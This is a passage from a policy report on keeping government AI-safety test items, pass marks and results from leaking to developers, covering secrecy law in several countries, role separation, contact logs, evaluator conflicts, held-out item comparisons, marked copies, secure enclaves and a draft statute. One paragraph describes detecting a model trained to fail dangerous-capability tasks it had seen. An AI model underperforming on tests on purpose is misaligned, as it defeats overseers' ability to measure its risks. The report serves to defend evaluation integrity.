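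Information can gain protection when the United States sends it to Britain. The Official Secrets Act covers confidential information that Britain receives from another government. Prosecutors must show that disclosure was likely to harm British interests abroad, but the information's confidentiality can be enough to prove this. An unclassified CAISI scoring plan might therefore have stronger criminal protection in Britain than in the United States.

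The Act also covers some information that Britain sends abroad in confidence. If such a finding about security or defence leaked from CAISI to an engineer in London, who then knowingly made a damaging disclosure of it, British prosecutors could charge the engineer.

Requests for public records also fall under the law of the country where they are made. Someone could ask CAISI for a British finding under the American Freedom of Information Act, and CAISI would need an American exemption to refuse. Britain's own freedom of information law has an exemption for confidential information from other countries, but officials must weigh the case for withholding the information against the public interest in disclosure.

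The EU has the most explicit rule. Article 78 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. No such arrangement with CAISI or the British institute appears to be public. Inside the EU, Article 78 applies to every authority that receives the information, although criminal penalties differ between countries.

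China's Article 19 forbids testers from illegally giving protected information to others, but it does not prohibit transfers that other Chinese laws allow. A foreign company that put its model through the Chinese process would therefore have to consider which other Chinese state bodies could lawfully receive its secrets. Apple has avoided part of this problem by using an Alibaba model for its Chinese service.

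## Safeguards that would prevent or expose a leak

An agency can reduce leaks by giving fewer people access to testing information, and by making leaked information less useful or easier to trace. Most of these measures don't require new laws.

### Separating test writers from developers

In a small office, the person who writes a hacking task may also explain the results to the developer. An agency could split these jobs. One group would write the test items and set the threshold, but would not discuss tests with developers. A liaison who had not seen the threshold or the unused items would talk to developers and pass on findings after a reviewer had removed anything the developer did not need.

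Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison to save companies' staff time. This would also prevent accidental hints, because the liaison would not know the thresholds. But advice would be slower and less useful, since an engineer repairing a safeguard would rather talk to the tester who got past it. An office as small as CAISI may not have enough specialists to fill both roles, and the arrangement would not stop a test writer from passing information to a friend.

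The same separation should apply to computer files. Charnock and colleagues list temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's role requires, and logs of the files each person opens. These controls are meant to protect developers' secrets, but they could also protect test items. According to the SEC, Jeffrey Wada took KPMG's inspection list from a database he had no reason to open, so a limit based on his current work might have blocked him.

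### Contact logs and equal feedback

Testers could log each conversation with a developer about a test, including who took part and what they disclosed. The log should also cover White House aides and other officials who ask for results, because a leak can pass through them. If a company's score later rose suspiciously, investigators could see who had spoken to its staff and what those people knew.

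If officials must log their meetings, the agency can discipline one for an unlogged meeting without proving what he said there. A dishonest official would not log a lunch at which he gave away the pass mark, but phone or calendar records could show that it took place. Logging takes staff time and may make testers more guarded, so a short form would probably work better than a full transcript.

An agency needs a written schedule to give all developers equal feedback. For example, every developer could hear about technical faults during the test, receive its scores after the agency has reviewed them, and then see the attacks that got past its safeguards. Testers who gave one developer feedback outside the schedule would have to record why.

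Giving every company the same feedback on the same schedule would mainly limit favouritism that involves no leak, such as a week of meetings for one company and a page of scores for its rival. It would not stop someone from privately tipping off a company. It could also delay an urgent warning, so the schedule would need an exception for serious dangers.

### Recusal and waiting periods

Federal rules require testers to withdraw from a developer's tests while discussing a job there, but let them join the company afterwards. Government recruits also face a one-year limit on testing a former employer's models. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for private auditors who come from a developer or leave to join one. Applying that recommendation to government testers would add a wait before they could join a company whose models they had tested.

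A waiting period before testers can take a new job is more effective if the test changes during it. If an agency replaces its items and detailed scoring rules every year, a tester who waits a year will know mostly outdated ones when they start the new job. The wait also makes a leak less useful for getting hired quickly. It doesn't stop testers from leaking while still in government, and departing testers lose income unless the agency pays them during the wait.

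Narrow wording can make such rules easy to satisfy. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of private evaluators, has a set of minimum conditions called AEF-1. Its checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the tested company or a direct competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that someone who had just left the company, or had a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

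An evaluator can also have ties to a competitor of the company it tests. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still held, but would not bar Goodfire from the work because of that stake. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire or has received OpenAI's secrets from it. A government agency hiring a testing firm should still ask whether the developer's rivals have invested in the firm, as well as whether the developer has.

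### The October 2026 talks with private evaluators

When Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with outside evaluators who would work inside their offices, the companies feared that the evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators inside one company from working at another at the same time.

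Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict editorial control over publication as recently as October 5, though Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by October 8. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. It gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors but withheld customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withheld the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other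 projects cannot see what the six are doing.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Newer partners get less freedom, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate, which is stricter than the federal rule, which exempts small shareholdings.

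OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo Research, one of the four, on its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

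These measures protect the developer from the tester. Some would work badly in a government test, because the agency must also protect its test from the developer.

| Measure | Value in a government test |
|---|---|
| Company staff observe the testers | Low, because the observers could read the test items |
| Testers may not work at a rival at the same time | High for individuals, but impossible for an office that tests several developers |
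| Testers cannot share a company's material with colleagues | High, if the office has enough staff |
| The company withholds its model architecture | High when the test does not require it |
| Testers can disclose that a company made redactions | High for published reports |

METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any ban on working for two developers at once evidently does not apply to whole organisations. CAISI could likewise limit each tester to one developer at a time. But if it had ten specialists for its five developers, each developer would get only two, and perhaps neither would know enough biology to test a model's abilities in that field.

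Redactions also make published findings harder to verify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. METR could describe the gaps, but readers could not check the missing evidence.

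### Comparing old and new test items

Agencies can also limit the damage from a leak by keeping some test items in reserve. MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, has a reserve of prompts that no model has processed. Those prompts cannot be in a developer's server logs, so a large difference between a model's scores on them and on used prompts may indicate that the model has been exposed to the used ones.

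Suppose an agency has used the same 100 harmful requests in a safeguard test for a year. It suspects that one developer has seen them, so it writes 100 new requests by the same method. It gives both sets to that developer's model and to four models from companies it does not suspect.

| | Old requests refused | New requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 92% | 76% | 16 points |
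| Average of the other four | 80% | 76% | 4 points |

The other models' results suggest that the new requests are slightly harder, which accounts for about 4 of the 16 points. The remaining 12 points could be chance. If the models' answers are independent, the standard error is about 6 points, so a difference this large in that direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time. An agency that checked 50 honest developers' models this way would expect to wrongly suspect one of them.

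Larger sets make the comparison much more reliable. With 400 requests in each set, the standard error would be about 3 points, and luck would be a very unlikely explanation. With 25, the standard error would be about 12 points, and the same result would be weak evidence.

On a test of dangerous abilities, the agency should also check whether the model does worse on old tasks than on new ones. If a model completes 60% of new hacking tasks but only 45% of old ones, its developer may have trained it to fail the tasks it had seen.

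The comparison does not show who leaked the items, or whether anyone did, since the developer could have taken them from its own logs. It can also miss leaked criteria. For example, a developer that learned every request would be in English would do as well on new English requests as on the old ones. Some new items should therefore differ from the old ones in language or format.

Test questions held in reserve lose much of their value once an agency sends them to a developer's servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this concern as the reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test and not on the fully held-out questions.

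### Replacing items

Regularly replacing test items limits how long a leak remains useful. If an agency replaces the oldest quarter of its items every three months, someone who obtains the whole test will know 75% of the current items after three months and none after a year.

Specialists have to write the new items, which may be expensive for biology or advanced hacking. Results also become harder to compare, because a score of 70% in March may not reflect the same ability as 70% in December. The agency can keep some items in both versions to link the scores, but the items it keeps longest are the most likely to have leaked. Replacing items does not change the threshold, and it does not help if someone leaks the test the week before the agency uses it.

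### Giving each holder a different copy

An agency can trace some leaks by making small changes to each person's copy of a test item. In a hacking task, it could vary file names and minor wording. Ten details with two options each allow 1,024 different copies. Three would be enough for an office with six testers, but extra details would help identify the source if only part of the item leaked.

Testers could also use a different version of a test for each developer. For example, CAISI could hide one piece of text as the "flag" when it tests OpenAI's model and another when it tests Google's. If Google's model later produced OpenAI's flag, investigators could infer that OpenAI's version had probably leaked. Such marks can survive training, as when Baidu's ERNIE model reproduced a typo from a public benchmark.

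The agency would have to check that the changes used to mark each copy did not make the task easier in some of them. Marks work best on copied text, because a tester who described the task aloud would probably leave them out. Two testers could find the marks by comparing their copies. A marked copy does not prove that its recipient leaked it, because someone else may have used the recipient's account. The method does not suit thresholds, because officials cannot make consistent decisions if each has a different number.

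### Secure enclaves

Running a model on the developer's servers exposes the test items to the developer, while running it on the agency's servers exposes the model to the agency. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, and they found that existing methods of outside testing seldom protect the evaluator's privacy.

A secure enclave is a computing environment that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the company operating the machine should be unable to read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. The developer and the tester each check that the fingerprint matches the software they approved, then send the model and the test items over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases only the results they agreed on, and shuts down.

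In 2024 OpenMined tried this with staff from the British institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset in place of real secrets. Agreeing on and completing the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, of which the transfers and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The trial showed that two organisations could approve a joint test, but it did not protect anything either needed to hide.

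Google DeepMind announced a more realistic pilot in August 2026. Its partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model, on confidential prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests. In one, the nonprofit AVERI used prompts from AILuminate's reserve, including some about weapons and cyberattacks. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The model and prompts ran together on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

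A developer's code could still copy the prompts out of the enclave if nobody inspected it. The method therefore lets a company hide parts of its code only if software confirms that those parts use approved operations that cannot send data elsewhere. In the pilot, Google could not replace all its proprietary code with operations that AVERI could check. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but it had to trust Google about the code it could not check.

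It also had to trust Google's cloud service, which ran the machine and verified the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to defeat the protection. That is less reassuring when the cloud company also owns the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that designers have often given up resistance to physical attacks to make enclaves run quickly. Google physically controlled the hardware. A government test would be safer on a machine that neither the agency nor the developer controlled.

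*Double Blind Evals*, half of whose authors worked for Google, acknowledges these limits and notes that the largest models need many chips working together, a setup the pilot did not include. According to the paper, the main obstacle is the time people need for legal agreements and code review, since the encryption slows the computing by less than 5%.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) suggest in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that government bodies could use the method for sensitive tests. CAISI is researching it with OpenMined, and NIST plans to use PySyft, the software used in both pilots. CAISI does not appear to have publicly reported an enclave test of an unreleased model.

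Specialised chips might eventually provide stronger guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would confirm which model was tested and show both sides only the final result. Confirming the model's identity would also make it harder for a developer to submit one version and release another.

Enclaves would mainly prevent developers from reading test items and testers from copying models. They would not stop an official who already knows the items, the threshold or the results from describing them to a friend. They also suit automatic tests better than long hacking exercises, in which specialists watch the model and change their approach. If testers could see every answer so that they could adjust the test, they would again learn things they could leak.

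### A law for testing information

These safeguards would not close a gap in criminal law. Someone who leaks an unclassified pass mark without being paid probably faces only discipline. Congress could close the gap by adapting the Procurement Integrity Act, replacing the parts that depend on a purchase. The table sets out a possible draft.

| Element | Possible rule | Change from the Procurement Integrity Act |
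|---|---|---|
| Information | Nonpublic criteria, items, results and developer material that a federal agency holds because of an AI test | No bid or contract needed |
| People | Officials, contractors' staff, advisers and guest researchers with access, including after they leave | Covers everyone who helps with a test |
| Disclosure | Nobody covered may knowingly give the information to someone not authorised to have it, or not authorised yet | Lasts until the agency publishes or retires the information; trade secrets stay protected for longer |
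| Developers | A company may not knowingly obtain or use leaked information, and must report any it receives within five working days | Adds the ban on use and the duty to report, including spoken tips |
| Jobs | Testers must report job approaches and may not take pay for a year from a developer whose model they personally tested | No minimum contract value |
| Penalties | Civil penalties of up to $50,000 for individuals and $500,000 for companies; up to five years in prison for selling information or deliberately helping a developer cheat | Same maximums, but the prison offence concerns a test instead of a contract |
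| Remedy | The agency cancels the affected result, retests with new items and tells any developer whose secrets leaked | Replaces the bid protest |

Under this draft, a CAISI tester who told a friend that the pass mark was 90% would break the law even if the friend paid nothing. The government would not have to prove that the number was property. If the friend worked for a developer and passed on the tip, the company would have to report it. The tester would face prison only if prosecutors proved that the tester intended to help the company cheat.

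Such a law could make testers afraid to give useful advice. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI after it dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak up or engage with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed the researchers' account.

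The law could limit this effect by requiring each agency to write down what its testers may tell developers, and by protecting anyone who follows those rules in good faith. Some testers would probably still wait for approval before answering a question, so each agency would need someone who could decide quickly.

The job restriction could deter recruits. A specialist who tested models from all five developers with CAISI agreements could not work for any of them for a year, which would rule out most of the best-paid jobs in the field. To reduce this problem, the agency could assign each tester to only one or two developers, pay people during the wait, and shorten the wait for those whose knowledge was already out of date. If these measures proved too expensive, Congress could drop the job restriction and keep the more important ban on disclosure.

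The most serious objection is that officials might use the law to hide mistakes or favouritism. Congress could reduce this danger by stating that the law gives agencies no new ground to refuse Freedom of Information Act requests. A secrecy statute enacted since 2009 can justify a refusal under Exemption 3 only if it expressly cites that exemption, so omitting the citation would help.

The law should also expressly preserve whistleblower protection. Officials are now protected when they give reporters unclassified evidence of a rigged test, and a law that specifically forbids disclosure could remove that protection. For the same reason, the ban on obtaining information should apply to developers, their competitors and people acting for them, but not to journalists.
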